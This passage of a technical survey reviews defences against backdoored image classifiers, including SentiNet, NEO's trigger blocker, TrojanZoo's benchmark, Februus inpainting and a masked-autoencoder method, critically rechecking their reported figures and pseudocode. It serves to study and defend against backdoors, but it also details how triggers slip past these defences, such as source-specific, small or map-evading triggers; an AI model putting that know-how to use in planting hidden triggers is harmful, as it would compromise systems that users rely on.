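The case with the lowest overlap in the table also has perfect recovery. The box was probably much larger than the trigger, which lowers the overlap but still removes the trigger. The low recovery rates on VGG-16 are more worrying, since SentiNet's best results came from networks of that type.

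These figures do not measure SentiNet itself, which uses a different threshold and subtracts the maps of other classes. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) also object that the 2020 test does not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the changed prediction. They add that the way researchers process a map after computing it can change how well a method appears to perform.

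*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) later tested the complete SentiNet defence against a backdoor hidden in a visual prompt, a learned pattern that a user adds to every image to adapt a ready-made network to a new task. Grad-CAM highlighted the trigger on two example photographs, but across four settings with optimised triggers, SentiNet accepted between 37.1% and 99.7% of the triggered images as clean. The paper attributes this to Grad-CAM's failure to locate the trigger accurately. The setting differs a lot from the one SentiNet was built for, but the result shows that a few convincing maps are weak evidence that Grad-CAM locates triggers reliably.

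### The AlexNet result

*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of trigger size, position and colour, compared Grad-CAM maps from four kinds of network. It used enlarged CIFAR-10 images with a black square in the top-left corner, each side 8% as long as the image's. In GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, the map shifted towards the trigger when the network had a backdoor and did not noticeably change when it had none. In AlexNet, an older network, the map stayed spread over the whole image.

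The map may still have been accurate, because the backdoor itself worked poorly in AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, only triggers in the middle of the image reached a high attack success rate. If a trigger in the corner rarely changed the prediction, an accurate map would probably not highlight it. The same problem arises with the earrings in Wenger and colleagues' experiment, because the network relied on the face instead.

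Abad, Tajalli and colleagues suspect that AlexNet resists backdoors partly because of where it uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, but say they are not certain. They judged the maps by eye, so they don't report how often Grad-CAM finds a trigger in any of the four networks.

### Relying less on the map

Chou and colleagues' argument is about how strongly a region influences the prediction, which Grad-CAM only estimates. The confirmation test measures this influence directly, but only for regions that the Grad-CAM map proposes. Some later defences therefore give the map a smaller role. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) uses Grad-CAM to narrow down the area and save time, then searches that area for the trigger by other means. It uses a heat threshold of 0.7 but expands the resulting rectangle,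 so the exact threshold matters little.

Other defences use the map to decide what to cover. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) places a black square over the hottest point. This greatly lowers the attack success rate for small patches, but the defender has to know the trigger's approximate size. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Februus, which was inspired by SentiNet and uses Grad-CAM to find the region to remove.

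*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* does without a map altogether. Its method copies 16 rectangles of increasing size from the centre of the suspect image, the smallest 10% as tall as the image and the largest 90%. It pastes each of them into the same position on 30 clean images, and also pastes the matching parts of the clean images onto the suspect. It needs only the predicted classes, from which it computes five shares:

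| Measurement | What the method does | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Pastes part of the suspect onto clean images | Clean images that take the suspect's class |
| Weakness | The same | Clean images that keep their class |
| Sensitivity | Pastes part of each clean image onto the suspect | Cases where the suspect keeps its class |
| Inverse sensitivity | The same | Cases where the suspect takes the clean image's class |
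| Noise invariance | Adds random noise to the whole suspect image | Cases where the suspect keeps its class |

Robustness is essentially the same count that SentiNet uses. Sensitivity covers the case where the copied rectangle misses the trigger. For example, one of the tested triggers consists of four pixels in the corners of the image, outside the central rectangle. When the method pastes the centre of a clean image onto the suspect image, these pixels remain visible and can keep the prediction on the target class.

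For each measurement, an outlier detector learns the normal range of values from the 30 clean images, and a final detector combines the five results. Checking a suspect image takes 1,440 classifier runs (16 × 30 for each of the three operations), about as many as the occlusion map in the earlier example, but the defender doesn't need the network's weights or its probabilities.

The paper reports results for 15 combinations of dataset and trigger. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.924 to 0.992. This is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. With a threshold chosen on another 100 clean images, the detector caught between 87% and 100% of triggered images and wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 11.2% of clean ones. On a digit classifier without a backdoor, false alarms reduced accuracy from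 98.95% to 95.86%.

The pasting contributed more for some triggers than for others. For sunglasses in face recognition, leaving out robustness lowered the score from 0.986 to 0.571, while leaving out any other single measurement left it at 0.895 or higher. For a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, the four pasting measurements together scored only 0.508 on CIFAR-10 and 0.746 on German traffic signs. Adding noise invariance raised those scores to 0.924 and 0.992.

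## 2019: Searching an image with a trigger blocker

Grad-CAM needs a network's internal values, which a company that sells predictions rarely shares with its customers. Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) presented NEO, a defence that needs only the predicted class, in *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*. NEO covers random parts of an image with a plain patch, called the trigger blocker, until the prediction changes. It then applies the confirmation test to the pixels under the patch. They published a revised version with more tests in a journal in 2022.

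NEO is meant for someone who gave training data to an outside company and received a classifier. It runs alongside the classifier and checks each image as it arrives. It flags images that contain a trigger and gives them new labels, which should be the correct ones.

Udeshi and colleagues write that NEO does not assume access to the training data, but its confirmation test uses labelled images from the training set. A user who supplied the data already has these images, but someone who rents a ready-made classifier would first have to collect clean images of every class.

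### Which triggers count as localised

A single patch can hide only a trigger that sits in one small area, so NEO is meant for localised triggers. To decide whether a trigger is localised, take the larger of its width and height, draw a square with sides of that length, and compare the square's area with the image's:

side = max(width, height)

localised if side² < δ × image area

The definition does not set a value for δ, but Udeshi and colleagues assume δ is at most 10% when they estimate how long the search takes. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a square of up to 70 pixels a side.

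Whether a trigger is localised depends on how far it stretches, not on how many pixels it changes. Three dots close together are localised. A strip of 100 by 5 pixels changes only 1% of the same image, but it is not localised because the smallest square that contains it covers 20%. Four single pixels in the corners of the image are not localised either, because their square is the whole image.

### Choosing the blocker's colour

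NEO sets the blocker's colour separately for each image to avoid matching the trigger's colour. It groups the pixels by colour with the k-means algorithm, which starts with three colours and assigns every pixel to the nearest one. The algorithm then replaces each colour with the average of its pixels and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The blocker gets the average colour of the largest group, which Udeshi and colleagues call the dominant colour.

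They give two reasons for using the image's dominant colour. A localised trigger covers little of the image, so its colour is unlikely to dominate. A patch in the dominant colour should also make the image look more like its clean original.

The first reason makes the blocker unlikely to match the trigger, but a match is still possible. In a photograph of a yellow warning sign, a blocker in the dominant colour could be close in colour to a trigger that is a yellow sticker.

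Udeshi and colleagues tested the second reason by comparing colour histograms, which count how often each colour occurs in an image. For 97.67% of the face photographs they used, adding the blocker brought the triggered image's histogram closer to the clean original's. But a histogram ignores where the colours are, so it can't show whether a covered face still looks like the same person. The network's predictions are better evidence of that.

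### The search and the confirmation test

For each image, NEO works through these steps:

1. It classifies the image. Call the result class A.
2. It places the blocker at a random position and classifies the image again. It does this 400 times, each time on the original image, and records every position that causes a transition.
3. For each recorded position, it notes the class that appeared, class B. It takes clean images of class B and pastes the pixels from under the blocker onto them, in the same position.
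4. If the share of these images whose prediction changes is above a threshold, NEO concludes that the position holds a trigger. It stops there and returns B as the corrected label.
5. If no position passes, the image keeps label A.

Suppose the classifier labels a digit 7, but labels it 2 when the blocker covers one corner. NEO then pastes the contents of that corner onto clean images of 2s. If the classifier labels most of them 7, the corner held a trigger. If it still labels them 2, the blocker probably hid part of the original digit, or the blocker's colour affected the prediction.

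The number 400 comes from an estimate that about 100 random placements are enough to cover a localised trigger almost completely, though the number needed depends heavily on the trigger's size.

Taking the test images from class B makes sense because, if the blocker has hidden a trigger, B is probably the image's true class, so NEO tests the pixels on the same kind of object they came from. But the test checks only the trigger, so B can still be the wrong label. If the blocker's colour changes the prediction to a third class, a trigger that works on every class will still pass, and NEO will return that third class as the correction.

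NEO also has no control like SentiNet's inert pattern. In a clean photograph of person A, the blocker might cover the eyes and change the prediction to person B. Pasting A's eyes onto photographs of B could then make even a network with no backdoor identify some of them as A.

In the written description, NEO counts the test images whose prediction changes to class A, but in the pseudocode it counts every change, whatever the new class. Suppose class A is "speed limit" and NEO pastes a harmless region onto 100 stop signs. The model then classifies 40 as speed-limit signs and 45 as warning signs. With a threshold of 80%, NEO would confirm a trigger if it counted every change, because 85% of the predictions changed. If it counted only changes to "speed limit", the rate would be 40%, and it would correctly reject the region.

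Udeshi and colleagues' 2019 pseudocode contained another slip. It compared the suspect image's predictions with and without the blocker, when it should have compared the clean image's predictions with and without the pasted pixels. The suspect image's two predictions always differ at this stage, so a program that followed the pseudocode would have confirmed every position. The test rejected some positions in their experiments, so their own program must have worked differently. They corrected the line in 2022.

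A region that passes the test also shows the user roughly what the trigger looks like. The 2019 paper claims that NEO was the first defence to isolate and reconstruct a trigger, but SentiNet had extracted suspicious regions from single images eight months earlier. SentiNet did, however, need access to the network's internals. NEO's reconstruction is a patch of the first triggered image, so it contains some background as well as the trigger.

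### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to separate triggers from harmless regions that change some predictions anyway. To set it, the defender cuts a random patch the size of the blocker from a clean image, pastes it onto 1,000 clean images, and measures the share whose predictions change. The defender repeats this with ten patches and calls the average share R. The threshold Λ should then satisfy

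R < Λ < 1 − R

and lie well above R. Udeshi and colleagues chose 0.8 for traffic signs, 0.475 for faces and 0.9 for digits. They acknowledge that the procedure gives a range and not the best value. Their text also describes confirmation as a change in the majority of images, although 47.5% is slightly less than half.

An average over ten patches can be low even when one patch changes many predictions. If nine patches each change 2% of the predictions and the tenth changes 60%, R is 7.8%. A threshold of 50% satisfies the rule, but the method would still mistake the tenth patch for a trigger.

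The patches are also random, whereas NEO applies the confirmation test only to regions that changed a prediction when covered. Those regions probably affect the network's predictions more than random ones do, so R is likely to underestimate how often harmless regions change predictions on other images.

### Reusing the first position

Once NEO has confirmed a trigger, it stops searching and places one blocker at the stored position on every later image. It runs the confirmation test only if the prediction changes. Most later images therefore need two runs of the classifier instead of more than 400.

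This works only if the trigger stays in the same place. Udeshi and colleagues assume it usually does, but Li and colleagues found that some triggers also work in other positions, and the position of a real sticker in a photograph depends on where the camera is. If the trigger moves, NEO covers the wrong spot, and the pseudocode has no step that starts a new search.

The stored position may also hide only part of the trigger, since NEO accepts the first position that passes. Covering only that part may not change the prediction for later images in which the target class has a larger lead, so NEO might miss them even when the trigger hasn't moved.

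### Tests on streams of 500 images

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on three backdoored networks. The first was the traffic-sign network from BadNets. The second was a face classifier backdoored with TrojanNN, a 2018 attack that retrains an already trained network on reconstructed data. The third was their own copy of the BadNets digit classifier, trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. For each network, they mixed 50 triggered images at random among 450 clean ones.

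| Network | Triggered images flagged before confirmation | Triggered images flagged after confirmation | Clean images flagged before confirmation | Clean images flagged after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 40 of 50 | 38 of 50 (76%) | 15 of 450 | 8 of 450 (1.8%) |
| Faces | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 (86%) | 39 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Digits | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |

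The best evidence for the confirmation test comes from the face images, where it removed all 39 false alarms without rejecting any triggered images. On traffic signs, it removed only seven of 15 false alarms and rejected two real triggers. Udeshi and colleagues point out that digits are an easy case because the trigger is tiny and usually near the edge, while the digit is in the middle.

With only 50 triggered images per network, the detection rates are imprecise. For traffic signs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 86%. If 10 images in 10,000 contained a trigger, as in the earlier SentiNet example, and the traffic-sign rates held, NEO would flag seven or eight of them along with about 180 clean images.

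The 86% figure for faces probably understates how well NEO worked. Udeshi and colleagues also compared the network's predictions for the mixed set with its predictions for the same 500 photographs without triggers. They report the overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of image-and-prediction pairs that the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. The index rose from 0.835 before NEO to 0.984 afterwards, which corresponds to an increase from 455 to 496 matching predictions out of 500.

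The trigger had therefore changed only 45 of the 50 predictions. Covering a trigger that has no effect is unlikely to change the prediction, so NEO probably detected the trigger in 43 of the 45 images where it worked.

### How many labels NEO corrects

Flagging an image does not guarantee that its new label is right, so Udeshi and colleagues also measured accuracy on sets in which every image had a trigger. For traffic signs they used 547 stop signs and all three BadNets triggers:

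| Images | Stop (correct) | Speed limit | Warning | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 504 (92.1%) | 28 | 9 | 6 |
| Yellow square | 30 (5.5%) | 458 | 7 | 52 |
| Yellow square, with NEO | 406 (74.2%) | 79 | 10 | 52 |
| Flower | 10 (1.8%) | 478 | 6 | 53 |
| Flower, with NEO | 443 (81.0%) | 39 | 12 | 53 |
| Bomb | 16 (2.9%) | 473 | 6 | 52 |
| Bomb, with NEO | 416 (76.1%) | 70 | 9 | 52 |

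The remaining loss on traffic signs is about 11 percentage points for the flower, 16 for the bomb and 18 for the yellow square. Udeshi and colleagues summarise it as about 11 points, which is true only of the flower.

Part of the loss comes from images for which the network returned no class. There were six of these among the clean stop signs and 52 or 53 among the triggered ones, and NEO did not reduce that number. For the flower trigger, they account for 47 of the 61 correct predictions that NEO failed to recover. The network still read only 11 more signs with the flower as speed limits than in the clean set. It read 51 more for the yellow square, the plainest of the three triggers, so covering worked less well against that one.

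On 2,622 face photographs, the trigger reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 6.4%, and NEO raised it back to 73.6%. On 500 digits, NEO restored all the correct labels for each of three triggers: two L shapes and a group of three dots.

### Several triggers, faint triggers and triggers for one class

The 2022 version adds four tests with more difficult backdoors, in networks that Udeshi and colleagues trained themselves. They ran each test on 100 triggered images:

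| Backdoor | Detected on MNIST digits | Detected on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two triggers with the same target class | 100% | 96% |
| Two triggers with different target classes | 100% | 88% |
| A trigger that works on one class only | 100% | 91% |
| A trigger that is 50% transparent | 100% | 86% |

These results cover only triggered images, so they don't show how many clean images NEO would have flagged at the same settings. The images are also only 28 by 28 pixels for MNIST and 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10.

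The tests with two triggers used a large square and a group of three small squares. Each trigger is localised, so a blocker can cover it. But NEO's pseudocode stores one position and never searches again. If the two triggers were in different places, NEO would have needed a separate search for each, and the paper does not explain how NEO handled this.

An opaque blocker covers a transparent trigger as well as a solid one, but transparency may make the trigger harder to confirm. The pixels that NEO copies from under the blocker are half trigger and half background, and the background from one photograph may look out of place in another.

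A trigger that works on only one class is called source-specific. For example, a sticker might make the network misread cars but not animals. According to Udeshi and colleagues, both Neural Cleanse and STRIP miss such backdoors. STRIP, a 2019 defence, blends a suspect image with clean ones and treats the suspect image as triggered if the prediction hardly varies.

They report that NEO also missed this backdoor at first, because its confirmation test used clean images from all classes. It detected the backdoor after they restricted the test to images of class B. But the 2019 pseudocode already takes its images from class B, so it is unclear which procedure the main experiments used. The CIFAR-10 backdoor was only partly source-specific, since its trigger also worked on 47% of images from other classes, compared with about 12% on digits.

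### From 4.4 milliseconds to more than a minute

The paper's summary gives NEO's speed as "as fast as 4.4 ms per input image". This is the best of nine measurements. Udeshi and colleagues timed NEO on streams of 500 images with 50 triggered ones, and varied how far into the stream the first triggered image appeared:

| Position of the first triggered image | Traffic signs | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
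| 10% of the way through | 6,863 s | 2,727 s | 2.2 s |
| 50% | 20,284 s | 6,391 s | 92 s |
| 80% | 33,060 s | 9,981 s | 141 s |

The 2.2 seconds for 500 images comes to 4.4 milliseconds per image. The slowest traffic-sign run took more than nine hours, or about 66 seconds per image.

Even the 2.2 seconds is hard to reconcile with the other digit runs, where NEO took about 0.36 seconds per image before it found the trigger. At that rate, 50 clean digits should have taken about 18 seconds.

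NEO spends almost all of its time on the search, which it repeats on every image until it confirms a trigger. Processing one traffic sign image took about 80 seconds. Some of this time may be avoidable, because the pseudocode recomputes the dominant colour for each of the 400 placements, even though the image stays the same.

Udeshi and colleagues argue that the long runs are unlikely in practice because an attacker will want to use the backdoor soon. But a classifier without a backdoor has no trigger to find, so NEO would take the longest on it, searching every image unless a false alarm stopped the search. At 80 seconds per sign, 500 images would take about 11 hours.

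The 2022 version also reports that NEO increases running time by only 29% on average. Every image in that test had a trigger, so NEO could finish its search almost immediately and reuse the trigger's position for the remaining images. The 29% is therefore the added running time after NEO has found a trigger.

### Comparison with defences that repair the network

Udeshi and colleagues compared NEO with two white-box defences that change the network itself. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the network briefly. Neural Cleanse retrains the network to ignore the small pattern it has computed. The table shows the attack success rate that remained after each defence:

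| Network | NEO | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.91% | 3.7% | not reported |
| Digits | 0.0% | 0.53% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 7.1% | not reported | 28.8% |

They conclude that NEO outperforms both, even though it has no access to the network's internals. But on digits it only ties with Fine-Pruning, and two of the six comparisons are missing.

The table's 7.1% for traffic signs is NEO's result for the flower, the trigger it handled best. The network still read 39 of 547 stop signs with that trigger as speed limits. The same calculation gives 12.8% for the bomb and 14.4% for the yellow square. Even the highest of these error rates is half of Fine-Pruning's 28.8%. The network also misread 5.1% of clean stop signs as speed limits, so some of these errors have nothing to do with the backdoor.

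The defenses also differ in practical ways that the attack success rate doesn't measure. Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning need the network's weights and some computing power, but they run only once, before anyone uses the network. NEO doesn't need the weights or any retraining, but it leaves the backdoor in place and has to check every image the classifier receives.

### TrojanZoo's independent measurement

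Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, built a software platform to compare backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions. They tested NEO and STRIP against eight attacks. For each attack they made ten backdoored networks and tested each network on 100 clean images and 100 triggered ones. They set both defences to flag 5% of clean images, then measured how many triggered images each one caught:

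| Attack | What distinguishes it | NEO | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed trigger chosen in advance | 29% | 7% |
| TrojanNN | Trigger that activates rarely used neurons | 23% | 13% |
| Reflection Backdoor | Trigger that looks like a reflection | 29% | 34% |
| Targeted Backdoor | Trigger in random positions | 36% | 27% |
| Latent Backdoor | Designed to survive retraining | 29% | 91% |
| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | Extra module that recognises the trigger | 64% | 10% |
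| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Similar internal responses to clean and triggered images | 28% | 7% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | Trigger and network optimised together | 29% | 99% |

NEO caught more triggered images than STRIP for five of the eight attacks, but on average it caught 33% and STRIP caught 36%. NEO's results varied much less between attacks, and it did especially well against the attack with an extra module. Pang and colleagues explain that this module has to recognise the trigger precisely, so covering even a small part of the trigger should disable the module.

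For BadNets, 29% is far below the 76% and 100% that Udeshi and colleagues reported, even though NEO was allowed more false alarms here. Failed triggers can't explain the gap, because the attack succeeded on about 93% of triggered images without a defence.

Trigger size is a more likely explanation. Pang and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and often used triggers of only 3 by 3 pixels. A blocker of that size has 900 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and only one of them hides the whole trigger. TrojanZoo's *input_filtering* documentation page lists a default of 100 random placements for NEO, a quarter of the number Udeshi and colleagues used. If Pang and colleagues kept that default, many of the searches probably missed the trigger. They also found that NEO caught more 6 by 6 triggers than 3 by 3 ones, which is consistent with small triggers being easier to miss.

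TrojanZoo's version of NEO also appears to search each image separately. Its running time is consistent with this, at 7.7 seconds per image compared with 0.18 seconds for STRIP. Searching each image separately can find a trigger that moves, and this version's second-best result was against the attack with random positions. But when the trigger always stays in the same place, this approach makes no use of the position NEO has already found. If NEO catches 29% of triggered images, it has a 97% chance of finding the trigger at least once in the first ten triggered images. It could then check that position first in later images, which might explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

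Reusing positions can also cause repeated errors, because NEO stores the first position that passes, even if it was a false alarm. Suppose 10% of images are triggered, and NEO catches 29% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean images. Searching 1,000 images separately would produce, on average, 29 correct detections and 45 false alarms. The first stored position would therefore have about a 61% chance of being wrong, and NEO would cover it in every later image. Reusing positions requires a much lower false-alarm rate, such as the zero out of 450 that Udeshi and colleagues measured on faces.

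According to a note on the documentation page, NEO assumes that the defender knows the trigger's size. Udeshi and colleagues stress that NEO does not need the trigger's exact shape, but their algorithm takes the blocker's size as an input and has no step for choosing it. TrojanZoo's code copies the height and width from the attack. If the measurements used that code, NEO reached its 29% on BadNets with information that a real defender would not have.

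## 2019 to 2026: Filling in the covered region, and what remains in the model

A plain blocker hides whatever part of the object lies under the trigger, and it adds a patch that the network probably never saw in training. NEO's coloured blocker makes this patch less unfamiliar but still hides the object. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, August 2019) found that cutting out a suspicious region and leaving it blank lowers a network's performance by up to 10%. Its defence therefore uses inpainting, filling the removed region with plausible content computed from the surrounding image.

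### How Februus cleans an image

Februus treats every image the same way, whether or not it contains a trigger:

1. The network classifies the image, and Februus computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, with the heat scaled from 0 to 1.
2. Februus cuts out the hottest region and puts a box of neutral colour in its place.
3. A separate network fills in the box.
4. The original network classifies the restored image, and the user receives that prediction.

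Februus has no confirmation test and doesn't determine whether an image contains a trigger. Doan and colleagues were thinking of systems such as self-driving cars, which must classify every sign and can't discard a suspicious one.

A threshold on the heat, called the sensitivity parameter, determines how much of the image Februus removes. As in SentiNet, a lower threshold selects more of the image. Februus sets the threshold once for each task, removing as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. This gave 0.5 for Belgian traffic signs, 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, and 0.8 for German traffic signs. Setting the threshold this way requires some labelled images, and computing the heat map requires white-box access.

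The network that fills in the box is part of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Februus has two discriminators. One judges the whole image and the other only the filled region, so the filling has to suit the scene and also look right up close. The generator learns to minimise

loss = difference from the real pixels − γ × (score for the whole image + score for the filled region)

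where each score is higher when the discriminator finds the result more realistic, and γ sets how much realism counts. Doan and colleagues trained the generator on unlabelled images with grey boxes of random sizes in random places, because a defender can't know where a trigger will be.

### What Februus measured

The triggers were a flower on CIFAR-10 images and Belgian traffic signs, a Post-it note on German traffic signs, and flag badges or a facial tattoo on photographs of 170 people.

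| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 100% | 0.25% |
| German signs | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Belgian signs | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 100% | 0.12% |
| Faces | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 100% | 0.00% |

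On both sets of traffic signs, Februus harmed clean images more than triggered ones. This is probably because the hottest region is the trigger in a triggered image, but in a clean image it is the part of the sign that the network relies on.

Februus took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, whereas NEO's search took about 80 seconds for one traffic sign. Februus is faster mostly because it uses the map instead of trying hundreds of positions.

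To test larger triggers, Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on the German signs. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image. At 25%, Februus still removed the trigger, and the attack success rate after cleaning was only 1.93%, but accuracy dropped to 80.61% because the generator had to fill in a quarter of the image.

They also tried more complicated backdoors on the face-recognition network:

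| Backdoor | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers with the same target class | 100% | 0.01% | 91.28% |
| Several triggers with different target classes | 100% | 0.04% | 91.80% |
| One trigger in several pieces | 100% | 0.32% | 91.42% |
| A trigger that works only on certain people | 97.95% | 15.24% | 83.61% |

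The source-specific backdoor in the last row did best against Februus. It activates only when the network recognises both the trigger and the person, so the heat in the map is probably spread over both. Doan and colleagues could have lowered the 15.24% by removing more of the image, but accuracy would have fallen.

Chou and colleagues argued that a trigger can't easily stay off a Grad-CAM map, but they tested this only on networks the attacker could not change. Doan and colleagues used the Belgian signs to test attackers who train the network. A mild effort to hide the trigger from the map made little difference to Februus. A strong effort lowered both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, and it reduced the network's average confidence to below 20%, which a defender could notice. These results are reassuring, but they come from one dataset and from training methods chosen by Februus's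 own developers.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) retested Februus on other networks in *Mask and Restore*, with less favourable results. They replaced Grad-CAM with two newer variants to suit the more complex networks. On CIFAR-10, with the kind of small network Doan and colleagues had used, the better variant left an attack success rate of 1.5%. On faces with ResNet-50, a much deeper network, it left 5.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 63.1%. On VGG-16, the type of network for which Doan and colleagues had reported 0%, it left 16.1%. The two papers used different triggers, but Sun and colleagues also gave Februus an advantage by choosing the best of three thresholds for each attack after seeing the results.

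### Scoring each location with random masks

Sun and colleagues propose a defence that needs only the image being checked and its predicted class. It uses a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained to rebuild images from fragments. The autoencoder divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares and can produce a recognisable picture even when 75% of them are missing. Sun and colleagues used a public version trained on ImageNet, with the same settings for every dataset and attack.

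The method hides a random 75% of the squares, lets the autoencoder rebuild them, and asks the classifier for a prediction. It does this with 25 different masks, in five rounds of five, and computes two scores for every square:

image score = average over the rounds of (1 − similarity between the original and the rebuilt square)

label score = number of masks that hid the square and changed the prediction / 25

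The method measures similarity with SSIM, a standard score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. For the comparison, it combines the five results of a round into one picture made entirely of rebuilt pixels, so that no piece of the original trigger remains.

The label score works like NEO's search, except that each mask hides many places at once. Suppose a trigger fits inside one square, and the prediction changes exactly when a mask hides that square. The trigger's square then scores about 0.75, but each of the other squares scores about 0.56, because most masks that hide the trigger hide that square too. With only 25 masks, some harmless squares will come close to 0.75 by chance.

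A larger trigger makes this worse. If the trigger spans four squares and any visible piece keeps the backdoor active, a mask has to hide all four, which happens 32% of the time. For nine squares, the figure is 7.5%. The image score doesn't have this problem, because the autoencoder can reconstruct more of the image incorrectly when the trigger is large.

Both scores are therefore noisy, and the method refines each of them in ten steps. In each step, it picks half of the most suspicious squares at random, favoring those with high scores and those that touch one another, since triggers are usually connected shapes. It hides and rebuilds that half, then classifies the image. If the prediction changes, each hidden square gains 0.05 and each of the others loses 0.05. If the prediction stays the same, the hidden squares lose 0.05 and the others gain 0.05. Over the ten steps, a square's score can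 move by up to 0.5.

Finally, the method averages the two scores and rebuilds the squares whose average exceeds a threshold. No single threshold suited every attack, so it uses five, from 0.4 to 0.6, and blends the results. If more than a quarter of the squares exceed the lowest threshold, it raises all five, on the assumption that a trigger does not dominate an image. The procedure runs the classifier about 47 times, compared with 400 or more for NEO, but it also runs the autoencoder about 50 times.

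### Telling a lost trigger from lost content

Covering 75% of an image with a plain blocker would often change the prediction just because it hid the object. The autoencoder restores most of the object, so a changed prediction more likely means that a trigger was removed. The image score adds evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. The autoencoder can usually predict fur or sky from the surrounding squares, but not a sticker.

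Neither score proves that a square is part of a trigger, because a small digit on a speed-limit sign is also hard to guess from its surroundings, and hiding it can also change the prediction. The method has no clean images, so it can't test whether the suspicious squares affect predictions on other pictures.

On small images the two scores complemented each other well. These are the attack success rates that remained on CIFAR-10, where the triggers were between one and three pixels wide and the attacks had succeeded at least 97% of the time before the defence:

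| Trigger | Image score only | Label score only | Both scores | Accuracy on triggered images with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, coloured | 20.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 90.7% |
| 2 × 2, white | 8.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 90.0% |
| 3 × 3, coloured | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 92.1% |
| 3 × 3, white | 8.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 90.5% |

A single-pixel trigger barely affects the similarity measure, so the image score often missed it. In another test, the label score alone became less effective as checkerboard triggers grew, because random masks often left part of the trigger visible. Using both scores worked at every size tested. Sample-specific triggers were harder, and on German traffic signs they still succeeded between 21% and 27% of the time, depending on the size of the autoencoder.

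On larger photographs with many classes, the defence damaged clean images far more. These results are for the larger of the two autoencoders:

| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| German signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
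| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

The loss of accuracy has little to do with the backdoor, since accuracy fell from 82.7% to 69.8% on a 100-class ImageNet network without one. Sun and colleagues describe the effect on networks without a backdoor as minimal, which is true of CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs but not of ImageNet.

With 50 and 100 classes, the network did better on triggered images than on clean ones after the defence. The condition for a changed prediction may explain this. In a triggered image, the target class usually stays ahead when a mask hides part of the object, so the label score points to the trigger. A clean image has no trigger, and when the rebuilt object looks slightly like another class, the label score points to the object. The method then replaces the squares needed to recognise the object.

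The image score accounts for part of the lost accuracy. On the 100-class photographs, clean accuracy was about 73% with the label score alone and 69% with both scores. The label score alone also did better on triggered images. Sun and colleagues note that the autoencoder loses fine detail in large photographs, which makes ordinary texture look suspicious.

Even so, replacing part of an image did better than regenerating all of it. DiffPure adds noise to the entire image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. In a comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was about 16% with DiffPure and less than 1% with the masked-autoencoder defence. DiffPure also altered facial features that the face-recognition network needed. TRIM, a 2026 defence, instead uses a diffusion model for inpainting.

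### Cleaning an image does not clean the model

Februus and the masked-autoencoder defence change the images but not the network's weights, so any trigger that gets past either defence still activates the backdoor. For this reason, Abbasi and colleagues list finding a trigger and repairing a model as separate goals.

Finding triggers can still help repair the model. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024) collects triggered images while the model is in use, then uses them to remove the backdoor. Defenders usually test a repair by checking whether the known trigger still changes predictions, but Abad and colleagues argue that this is not enough.

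Their argument divides the network into two parts. The first part turns an image into activations, and the last part, g, turns the activations into a class. Training with a trigger teaches the first part to move triggered images into what they call the backdoor region:

backdoor region = all activations z for which g(z) = target class

The first part of the network compresses many pixels into far fewer activations, so many different images produce the same activations. Abad and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which turns long inputs into short codes. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same code, but nothing in backdoor training prevents two images from producing the same activations. Other patterns should therefore reach the same region as the original trigger, and Abad and colleagues call these alternative triggers.

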